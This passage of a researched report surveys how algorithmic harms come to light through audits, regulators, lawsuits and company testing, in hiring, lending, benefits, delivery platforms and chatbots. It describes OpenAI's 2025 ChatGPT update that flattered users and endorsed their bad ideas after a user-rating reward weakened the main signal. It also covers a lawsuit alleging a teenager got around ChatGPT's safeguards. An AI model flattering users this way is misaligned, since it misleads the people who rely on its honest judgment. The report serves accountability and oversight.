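*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that lawmakers have paid too little attention to these arrangements. Several proposals, and New York City's law on hiring software, spell out what an audit must contain but leave the company to commission it. In one of the paper's examples, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired a consulting firm to audit its product and controlled how the results were released. Public accounts of the audit conflicted.

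A company can use an outsider's test method in its advertising. Clearview AI boasted that its face search was "100% accurate" across demographic groups under a method the American Civil Liberties Union had used to test facial recognition. The claim did not address the main complaint against Clearview, that it had taken the photos without permission.

Paid auditors have a big advantage in access. The company can let them test a system before release and examine data that no outsider will ever see. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, accept that well-designed internal audits can work, but warn that they can also give false assurance.

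### Systems that outsiders cannot query

Almost all the audits above tested something the public could buy, use or watch. A nursing home patient can't query nH Predict, because only the insurer's contractor can enter a medical record and read the result. A researcher who got access would still need thousands of realistic records to test it. Benefits formulas and police risk scores are just as hard to access.

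Hiring software is a partial exception, since anyone can apply for a job. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap in the earlier example, where employers select 12% of one group and 8% of another, an auditor would need to send about 880 fake applications for each group, or nearly 1,800 in total. Someone at a real company may have to read each one that passes the screen. Detecting the gap would show only that the employers treated the groups differently, not whether the software or a recruiter was responsible.

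Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in other industries, such as finance, food and health care, and every system gave auditors some way to see confidential information. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved academic researchers request data from very large online platforms, which may help with cases like Facebook's, but it doesn't cover an insurer's software or a landlord's tenant scores.

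The available tools have the same gap. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI. Only 45 help discover harms, a category that includes tools for finding out which algorithms are in use. Most of the others help auditors who already have a system to test.

### Lawsuits and blocked accounts

Auditors often have to break a company's rules, because many websites forbid fake accounts and automated data collection, and a realistic test may need both. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political ads with data that volunteers had donated. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) over the nonprofit's research on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the suit the following year, but a small nonprofit can't count on winning or on being able to afford a long lawsuit.

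American criminal law has become less of a threat to outside researchers. Some who wanted to use fake profiles to test hiring websites for discrimination asked a court whether this would be a computer crime. In 2020 a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms of service was not a crime under the main US hacking law. But the company can still close an auditor's account, which usually ends any audit that depends on it.

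Researchers from Stanford, MIT and elsewhere have proposed a safe harbor, a promise by companies not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) compares this to computer security, where many companies pay outsiders to find bugs. The comparison is encouraging but only partly apt, because a security hole threatens the company too, whereas a skewed algorithm may be making it money. Companies have little reason to invite people to look for flaws they profit from, so a voluntary promise will probably protect testers least where they are most needed, and a law protecting them would be better.

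### Reporting what they find

An auditor who finds a flaw still has to persuade someone to fix it, because usually nobody is obliged to. Publicity can help, and so can another institution adopting the auditor's method. The US government's regular tests of facial recognition didn't measure differences between demographic groups until an outside audit, Gender Shades, exposed them. The government then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

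Auditors who find a flaw may not know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Many researchers didn't know that the developers' own forms existed. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports, and the forms had between seven and 53 fields. There was little sign that developers passed reports to competitors, even though models from different companies often share a weakness.

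The team built a form, with six required questions, that can send one report to many developers, security agencies and databases at once. It keeps no copy unless the reporter chooses to send one, which should reassure people who fear a lawsuit. Several recipients have agreed to take part, but nobody has yet measured whether the form gets more flaws reported or fixed.

The form lets a researcher who has broken a chatbot warn its maker and the maker's competitors. It would do less for someone who showed that a landlord's tenant score was unfair. Their report might reach a database, but the form isn't designed for filing with regulators, and the landlord would have no duty to reply.

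## Regulators and courts that can demand records

A landlord can ignore a researcher's report but not a subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over documents or testify. Regulators and courts have four main ways to obtain an organization's records, and they differ in what has to happen before each can be used.

- In a routine examination, an agency that supervises an industry checks firms on its own schedule, without waiting for a complaint.
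- In an inspection, officials visit a company and look at the system while staff operate it. They may come on a schedule or after a tip.
- With a subpoena or a civil investigative demand, an agency that has opened an investigation orders records in writing, as the FTC did with AI developers in 2026.
- Court disclosure is open only to the parties in a lawsuit, so somebody must sue first, and usually has to get past a motion to dismiss.

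Most regulators and courts start with a suspicion, so we should expect them to be better at proving failures than at noticing them first. The cases so far fit that. The FTC supplied the proof against Rite Aid and Cox, and the Dutch data protection authority supplied it in the childcare benefits scandal, but staff, reporters or parents had noticed the problems first. Unless the law makes companies report their own failures, a routine check is the regulator's best chance of finding one that nobody has complained about.

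### Examining lenders without a complaint

Examiners at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises large US banks and many other lenders, studied how credit card and auto lenders scored applicants. CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes the review and does not cite a complaint as the reason for it.

Examiners compared outcomes by race at the card lenders and found that Black and Hispanic applicants did disproportionately badly on both approval and pricing. They traced part of the gap to particular scoring models. Using free software designed to reduce such gaps, they built alternative models that kept each lender's credit strategy and type of machine learning algorithm. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to narrow the gap meaningfully and predict about as well.

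A lender accused of disparate impact can defend a model as a business necessity, but the defence fails if another model would meet the same need with less discrimination. Chien and colleagues explain that such models often exist because two models can be almost equally accurate overall and still differ internally, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. For example, each might misjudge 500 of 10,000 applicants, but not the same 500. An outsider with a fake application cannot search for a less discriminatory model, because the search requires the lender's data.

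Some of the auto lenders' models had more than a thousand input variables. Some lenders had identified the inputs that best predicted applicants' race or another protected characteristic, and had kept them without documenting a clear business reason. The analysts at those lenders had therefore noticed a warning sign before the examiners did.

Examiners also found that auto lenders had not checked whether the reasons they gave rejected applicants were accurate. The law requires specific reasons. An applicant who gets an inaccurate one may spend a year paying down a debt that had little to do with the decision, and she will have nothing useful to tell a lawyer.

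For the card lenders, the notice and proof entries are both "regulator", by January 2025 at the latest. The action entry is also "regulator", because the lenders had begun to carry out the examiners' instructions. But the CFPB gave no figures for the size of the gaps and named no lender, and it writes "institutions" when it may mean only one. Outsiders can't check the findings, and the rejected applicants presumably never heard of them. These failures would also be hard to enter in an incident database without a company name.

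### The end of the search for disparate impact

The CFPB has since stopped looking for this kind of failure. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the bureau told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders or enforcing fair lending law. It instead looked for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A rule that took effect on July 21, 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, does not cover disparate impact.

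The bureau argues that the act's wording, unlike that of the Fair Housing Act, doesn't allow a test based on effects. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* quotes Brad Lipton, a former senior CFPB official, who called the rule "an open invitation to some of the biggest companies in the world" to discriminate by race. He thinks the courts may reject it. A model can produce a racial gap without anyone intending it or giving the model data on race, so an examiner who looks only for intent will probably miss the gap.

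According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), the rule will probably matter most for products outside the Fair Housing Act, such as credit cards and auto loans, the two products in the January 2025 report. State laws against disparate impact still apply, but a state would have to conduct the examinations.

The bureau has also cut back its examinations and enforcement. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on December 1, 2026 in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* that the CFPB had closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It had begun one new enforcement case since changing its priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past. Almost 40% of its staff left between January 2025 and July 2026. The CFPB told GAO that the changes were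 meant to reduce the burden on companies and respect the legal limits of its authority. It plans to leave more supervision to states with "ample authority" but has not said which ones, and it has pulled out of joint examinations with states.

Even the record of past examinations is shrinking. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed over a decade of guidance and public records from its website, according to Berry (2026), *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports*.

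Routine examination can find failures that nobody has complained about, but it depends on an agency's budget and on what its leaders count as a failure. When a newspaper drops a story, a rival can take it up, but no other body has taken over the CFPB's access to card lenders nationwide.

### Foodinho

Italy's data protection authority has investigated Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, more than once. In July 2021, it fined Foodinho €2.6 million over how the company managed its 19,000 riders and ordered it to change its algorithms, according to PYMNTS (2021).

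On October 1, 2022, a rider named Sebastian Galassi had a fatal road accident in Florence while delivering for Foodinho. The company disabled his account, and the platform sent him a standard message about it. The authority opened an inquiry because newspapers reported this, according to its decision (Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024)). A unit of Italy's financial police inspected the company in December 2022 and again in February and March 2023. It returned in July 2023 after the authority received a tip about the riders' app.

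The inspectors had Foodinho's staff log in and open the records. Galassi's account was marked "DISABLED (Reason-other)", because the menu of reasons didn't include death. The company said an employee had disabled the account by hand to stop anyone else from using it, and that the dismissal message had gone out by mistake. If so, the message was a clumsy form letter, although it sounded as if an algorithm had dismissed a dead man.

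The inspectors also learned how the platform scored its riders, and this affected far more people. The score had four parts, each running from 0 to 5. In Florence, the number of orders a rider had delivered counted for 45%, customer ratings for 33%, work during the busiest hours for 17%, and not missing booked shifts for 5%. Before combining the parts, the platform stretched each one to fill the whole scale within a city. If the lowest customer score in the city was 4 and the highest was 5, a rider with 4.2 got:

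(4.2 − 4) / (5 − 4) × 5 = 1

The best-rated rider kept a 5, so the gap between them grew from 0.8 points to 4. At a weight of 33%, that puts the first rider about 1.3 points out of 5 behind overall, even though his customers had been nearly as happy as anyone's. Foodinho gave riders some information about the score in videos and newsletters, but a rider would have had trouble discovering this effect from his own ratings.

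Company staff also told the inspectors that Foodinho had deactivated 6,369 accounts in 2022 and blocked 53,861. Only 36,545 riders had made a delivery in roughly that period, so the number of blocked accounts probably counts many riders more than once. The company often blocked riders for routine reasons, such as an expired document or undeposited cash, and sent the first notice of a block automatically.

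In November 2024 the authority fined Foodinho €5 million for illegally processing the data of more than 35,000 riders. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) notes that the company had continued several problematic practices after the first fine. The authority also banned it from processing riders' biometric data. Foodinho said it had stopped its facial recognition checks in July 2022, before the inspectors came. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the company chose to pay a reduced fine rather than contest the measures, and it got another 90 days to make the changes.

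The notice entry for the message to Galassi is "journalists, 2022", and the proof and action entries are "regulator". The authority had already fined Foodinho over its rider algorithms 15 months before the accident, but its inspectors returned because of press reports, not because of a scheduled check on the first order.

### How much a regulator can miss

When a regulator checks companies and finds almost nothing, either there is little to find or it isn't checking well. In New York City, a second official body checked the same companies, which is rare.

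New York City's enforcement commissioner at the time, Mayuga (2025), told the city council that Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023 and can seek up to $1,500 per violation per day.

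Few employers published the required documents. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human decisions and lets employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't distinguish an employer with no such tool from one hiding it, a situation the paper calls "null compliance". PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* also reports that many employers don't record applicants' race and gender, which the audits need.

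A regulator could tell the two kinds of employer apart by asking them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city instead reviewed 32 companies whose published audits had already been found by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, and that it found one problem. The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, then reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, data and methods, and where the employers had posted the results.

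If the one problem the city found was among the 17 the state found, the city caught about 6% of them. With numbers this small, a regulator that usually catches as many as 29% of problems could have a rate that low by chance, but even 29% would be poor.

The state called the violations potential, and the city declined to investigate them fully, so nobody has confirmed them. The Comptroller was auditing the city's performance and may have read the rules strictly. But if only half of the 17 were real, the city would still have missed most of them. Since the sample left out every employer that had published nothing, neither review shows how many of those employers were breaking the law.

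Complaints weren't filling the gap, as the department received very few in two years. When the state's auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline posing as complainants, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. If real callers were lost at the same rate, fixing the helpline would quadruple the phone complaints, but there would still be few. An applicant who doesn't know a tool was used can hardly complain that its audit is missing. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, likewise note that violations of this law often show up only in structured reviews.

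The city's technology office had also agreed to advise the department on whether a tool fell under the law, but staff didn't consistently ask. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that, because of limited resources, it relied mainly on complaints. It accepted 10 of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The recommendations it rejected included finding out why complaints were so rare and setting up a process for finding violations without them.

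That may change under new leadership. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) expects more aggressive enforcement from the department in general under Commissioner Sam Levine, with more money and staff. But even if every employer complied with Local Law 144, that would show only that they had commissioned and published proper audits, not that their tools were fair.

### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

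In the two home care cases, the agencies that ran the formulas also held the records, and people had to sue to find out how the formulas worked.

Arkansas's Medicaid programme, which pays for the care of people with low incomes, used to have nurses decide how many hours of help a disabled person needed at home. In 2016 it began using an algorithm that grouped people by their answers to an assessment and gave each group a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Another person wrote asking the state to turn the algorithm off. Johnson and colleagues report that nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours had fallen.

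Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, sued on behalf of people who had lost care and used the cases to question those who had designed and installed the system. The cases revealed that the software company had installed a version that failed to account for diabetes properly and had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people, mostly by giving them too few hours of care. De Liban also found problems that weren't coding errors. One assessment recorded that a person with an amputated foot had "no foot problems", which could lower the algorithm's estimate of how much help the person needed.

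The patients had noticed the cuts at once, but they couldn't have found a coding error from a letter that gave a number of hours. The state could have found it but apparently hadn't. The court struck down the system because the state had adopted it without proper public notice. Plaintiffs can therefore win without proving what a formula got wrong. This helps when records are poor, but it also means that a court ruling isn't always a finding about how the system worked.

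In Idaho, the Medicaid budgets of adults with developmental disabilities fell, and the state refused to say how it had calculated them, calling the formula a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho sued, and a federal judge made the state disclose it. According to the plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Eppink, their experts found that the state had built the formula from past records after throwing out about two thirds of them because of data entry errors and nonsensical figures. The state's own tests had shown unexplained differences between regions, and the formula had basic statistical flaws. In 2016 the judge ruled that the programme violated the plaintiffs' right to due process.

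State officials had seen a sign of trouble in their own tests and used the formula anyway. The state may therefore have had the earliest documented notice of the problem, depending on when it ran the tests. In Arkansas, the notice entry is "people harmed, 2016". The proof in both cases came through court disclosure, and the action entries list the courts.

This kind of proof is expensive, but Idaho's plaintiffs could share the cost. Spread over the roughly 4,000 people in the class, the $40,000 for experts and 2,000 hours of lawyers' time come to only about $10 and half an hour each. One person contesting one budget could not have afforded it. The case was possible because the same formula applied to everyone and a nonprofit was willing to pay up front. If the formula had harmed only 40 people, they might never have found a lawyer.

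### False fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency launched a system called MiDAS in October 2013, partly to catch people who claimed benefits while working. It compared claims with what employers reported and, for a time, could issue a finding of fraud with no human involved. The penalty could be four times the benefits in question, plus interest.

One error came from averaging. Employers report wages by quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight, the system would calculate that she had earned $500 every week, including the eight for which she had reported no earnings. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that she no longer checked, and recorded a failure to reply as an admission.

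People who got these findings knew they were wrong, and some appealed. A federal lawsuit followed in April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated findings later that year. It then reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 93%. A fuller review, which became public in 2017, covered 40,195 automated findings and found that 85% were wrong. These figures are credible because the agency was checking its own work and had an incentive to report few errors.

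The fuller review also covered 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44% of those were wrong. Many false accusations were therefore made even when staff were involved. The figures don't prove that staff involvement halved the error rate, because staff may have handled different cases.

This case is listed as noticed by "people harmed", and the agency supplied the proof from its own files. It had those files all along, and a random check of 100 findings in the first month would very likely have exposed the problem. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the people accused could seek damages from the state, and a $20 million settlement followed.

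### When the records are already public

The lawsuit against Navy Federal Credit Union involved records that outsiders didn't have to demand. Public data on US mortgages includes applicants' race and covers people whom lenders rejected as well as those who got a loan.

The regulator for credit unions used data from 2020 and 2021 to study racial disparities across the industry and published the results in November 2022. In December 2023 CNN analyzed the 2022 data and reported that Navy Federal had approved conventional home purchase loans for more than 75% of white applicants and less than 50% of Black applicants. Applicants sued within days, citing the regulator's study. A judge let the disparate impact claims go ahead in 2024, but no court has found that Navy Federal discriminated.

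Such a gap could have an innocent explanation. Navy Federal objected that the analysis left out credit scores, savings and applicants' history with the credit union, and the public data doesn't include credit scores. CNN had controlled for income, loan size and other factors, which weakens the objection but doesn't refute it. Settling the question would require the credit union's own files, just as investigators in the Apple Card inquiry needed the bank's. Complaints are a poor way to detect a pattern across thousands of strangers, but the public data showed one. It also gave the plaintiffs enough to get into court, where they can request the credit union's files.

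The notice entry for Navy Federal is "journalists, 2023" because the regulator's study covered credit unions in general. Mortgages are also still covered by the Fair Housing Act, so plaintiffs can sue over discriminatory effects. Credit cards and auto loans have no comparable public data, and the CFPB's new rule also removed the federal effects test for them.

### Records that investigators cannot get

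The power to demand records is of little use if the company didn't keep them. Chien and colleagues looked at 15 US enforcement actions over algorithmic discrimination and found that companies often hand over incomplete or inconsistent information, sometimes because of poor documentation and sometimes on purpose. Rite Aid's first face recognition system couldn't record whether a match was right. A lender that replaces its model in 2024 and deletes older data can give an investigator in 2026 complete and accurate records of the new model when the investigation concerns the old one. Chien and colleagues suggest that researchers develop ways to reconstruct old models from fragments of code and logs.

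Companies often lack data on race because they were never allowed to collect it. Lenders, for example, generally may not ask card applicants their race, so investigators estimate it, most often with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. This method starts with the racial makeup of everyone with the applicant's surname and adjusts for where the applicant lives. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, so the odds that the applicant is Black start at one to one. If the applicant's neighbourhood is home to 0.02% of the country's Black residents and 0.01% of its white residents, the odds double to two to one, a 67% chance.

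These errors can hide part of a real gap. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, and a fifth of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other. The investigator will see approval rates of 58% and 52%, so a 10-point gap will look like a 6-point gap. That assumes the mistakes are unrelated to who gets approved. If the method tends to misclassify Black applicants in wealthier, mostly white areas, it could exaggerate the gap instead.

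Trade secrecy claims delay investigators more often than they stop them. Idaho's trade secrecy argument failed, although the court in the nH Predict case let UnitedHealth withhold its source code. Courts commonly let the other side's experts see confidential material if they agree not to share it. The plaintiffs then learn what went wrong, but researchers, reporters and people harmed by the same product elsewhere may not.

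Settlements can have the same effect. When Allstate settled the 2007 case over its insurance premiums, it agreed to adopt a new pricing algorithm, but the settlement documents don't describe how the company developed it. A sealed settlement discloses even less. The Italian authority, by contrast, published its Foodinho decision, including the scoring weights. Campaigners want unions in the other countries where Glovo operates to use the decision because they could then skip the investigation, according to EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*. Anyone suing over a formula whose records are sealed has to start over with new experts.

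## Companies' own tests, monitoring and staff

A company doesn't need a subpoena to read its own logs, so it is usually better placed than anyone else to find a fault in its system. When a customer or a reporter finds the fault instead, people tend to conclude that the company's internal testing failed. Four different situations can give that impression:

- the company did not look;
- it looked and missed the fault;
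- it saw the fault and did not act;
- it saw the fault and fixed it before anyone outside knew.

As a remedy, a legal duty to test would help at a company that never tested, but it would do little about one that already has the results and is ignoring them.

### Not looking

The FTC alleges that Rite Aid didn't test the accuracy of its facial recognition, even during the pilot.

Rite Aid could have compared confidence scores across stores and groups of enrolled people using data it already held. Alerts with low scores were more likely to be wrong. According to the complaint, low scores were significantly more common at stores in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group than in areas where white residents were. They were also more common for enrolled people with typically feminine names. Poor photos or bad lighting might have caused the low scores, rather than the software,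 but the comparisons would still have shown headquarters which stores to examine.

Store employees were marking false matches all the while, so "the company did not look" means that nobody with authority over the programme did.

### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI tested its April 2025 update to ChatGPT in several ways and still released a model that flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The case was not an enforcement action, and most of what is known about the tests comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is unusually frank but is still the company's account of its own mistake.

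OpenAI trains its chat models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several measures, such as correctness and safety. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of the pre-launch tests measured it. In an A/B test, which compared a small group of users given the update with other users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts who chat with each new model before release said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns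 against the good test results and launched the update.

A bigger A/B test would not have helped, because the test measured what users liked, and people often like flattery. Suppose 52% of users prefer the more flattering of two answers. In 100 comparisons, that result is indistinguishable from a coin toss, but in 10,000 it is four standard errors above 50% and looks like overwhelming evidence that the flattering answer is better.

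OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. With some 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, users tested the update more that weekend than any staff could have. They posted examples of the problem, and by Sunday the company could see it in their feedback and its own monitoring. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

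The notice entry is "company, 2025" because OpenAI's testers sensed a problem before the launch. They couldn't say what was wrong, so the case mostly belongs with faults that a company looked for and missed. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to let such doubts block a launch even when the metrics look good.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that OpenAI's automated checks flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

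OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk long before he used it, and that he had got around its safeguards in breach of the terms of use. These are the two sides' positions, not findings.

If the figures are right, OpenAI's software detected signs of danger, but the figures don't show that any employee saw them. Unread scores are more like the data Rite Aid never examined than like a warning that somebody ignored. Still, hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag, and a company can design its system to pass such an account to a person. A month after the lawsuit, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can notify parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress.

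### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI employees read the messages of a user who later killed eight people. On February 10, 2026, the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, shot and killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting. Its automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). About a dozen employees discussed whether to tell the Canadian police, and management decided not to, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. An OpenAI spokesperson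 said the messages had not met the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

The law professor Emily Laidlaw says in The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026) that reporting every suspicion to the police is "just not workable". A rough calculation supports this. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million users is planning an attack, and an automated check catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 other users. The check would flag 450 planners and about 50,000 innocent people, so fewer than one report in 100 would be right.

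But Van Rootselaar's account was more than a raw alert, because OpenAI employees had reviewed it and the company had found it worrying enough to ban. The Logic reports that OpenAI later told Canadian ministers it would have sent her messages to the police under its new protocols, so there was evidently a workable threshold that covered her case. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

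Seven victims' families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the suits blame GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT that OpenAI had updated a year earlier. Thirty people who had been at the school sued on September 2, and British Columbia's government is now suing too. Premier David Eby blamed OpenAI for the September suits because it left a mediation process (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

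The September complaints go further than the earlier ones, alleging that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the team responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. The lawyers make part of this allegation "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't claim to know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision and denied that public relations played any part.

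In September, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On December 3, a judge rejected its request to keep all of Van Rootselaar's chat logs sealed. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) gives the release date as December 8, with conversations about making weapons withheld. The logs should show what ChatGPT told her and what its monitors could see, but the plaintiffs will have to use internal messages and testimony to establish who decided against calling the police.

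The notice entry is "company, 2025". The ban was an action of sorts, but it only lasted until she opened another account.

### Canada's response

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. The version published by the Parliament of Canada would require a chatbot to break off a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, then direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. Companies would also have to give users a way to report a chatbot's failures, but in a private conversation like Van Rootselaar's, the only user who could have reported one was the person planning the attack.

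The bill requires companies to publish their criteria for calling the police, "if any", and statistics on the notifications they make, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026). It does not require them to call the police. Publishing the criteria would let people argue about the threshold before a tragedy. But a count of notifications leaves out accounts that a company reviewed and decided not to report, as OpenAI did here.

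The law professor Michael Geist argued soon after the shooting that making companies report private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage more surveillance (Geist, 2026). That supports a high threshold for reporting, but it's a weaker objection to reporting an account the company has already read and banned. The bill is still in committee, and members will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

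### Amazon's hiring tool

Amazon found a serious fault in its own hiring software. The public learned of it three years later, in October 2018, when Reuters published an account from five people familiar with the project, who spoke anonymously. Reuters reported that Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars.

By 2015, Amazon had realized that its recruiting software was not treating men and women alike for technical jobs. The software had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men. It marked down résumés that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the software neutral towards those terms but could not be sure that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team working on it by the start of 2017.

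Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. If the sources are right, the tool may have led Amazon to reject some women, who had no way of finding out.

The entries for notice, proof and action are all "company". If the five people had kept quiet, the case would be missing from every public count, like the other private fixes that make the 5% figure for internal detection too low. Perversely, checking its software also led to embarrassment for Amazon, because the tool became a standard example of AI bias, while companies that never tested theirs avoided this.

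### What employees can see

Employees also noticed problems early in several other cases. Rite Aid's security agents recalled false matches from 2013, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax authority warned her superiors in 2017, and NaviHealth's staff objected to early discharges in 2021. Unlike an applicant or a patient, an employee often sees many results and knows which system produced them. An employee may also have a manager's memo explaining what the system is for.

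*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 law review article by Katyal, argues for protecting whistleblowers because companies use trade secrecy to keep outsiders from examining their algorithms, while employees already have access from the inside.

Hadan and colleagues' count of three whistleblowers probably understates the role of staff, because their method can credit the media when an employee gives documents to a reporter. It would probably credit the media for revealing Amazon's tool and the NaviHealth targets that STAT published.

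Employees don't see everything, and a former employee may have a grudge, so an investigator has reason to check a whistleblower's report against the records.

### Protection for whistleblowers

An employee who speaks up can lose her job, and her employer may sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws gave too little protection, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried the employees were not yet regulated.

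California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. It bars developers of the most powerful AI models from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the act, or a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most other staff. It also leaves out people at companies that only use AI, such as a drugstore's security guards or an insurer's case managers. A danger counts as catastrophic only if, among other conditions, it risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. A danger on the scale of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed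 eight people and injured about two dozen, would not meet that threshold, and neither would a biased hiring tool.

Workers not covered by SB 53 depend on older laws. US employment law forbids retaliation against people who oppose discrimination at work, which could have protected an Amazon engineer who complained internally about the hiring tool. California also protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities or to a supervisor. Neither protection would give much help to a case manager who thought her discharge targets were cruel but legal.

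SB 53 protects an employee who goes to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company, but not one who goes to a newspaper. A US trade secrets law similarly gives immunity to someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other violation, but not to someone who gives it to a reporter. Yet staff exposed the failures at Amazon, Rite Aid and NaviHealth by going to reporters, which neither law protects.

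European law is broader. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees. It can also protect someone who goes public, for instance if the authorities failed to respond in time or the public is in imminent danger. But the person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the law.

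Whistleblower rewards are another gap. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees were more willing to report corporate fraud when the law offered them money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in large cases, but only for violations of securities law. An employee might therefore receive a large award for reporting that an AI company misled its investors, but she could at best hope to keep her job if she reported that its chatbot endangers teenagers.

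### Does liability discourage looking?

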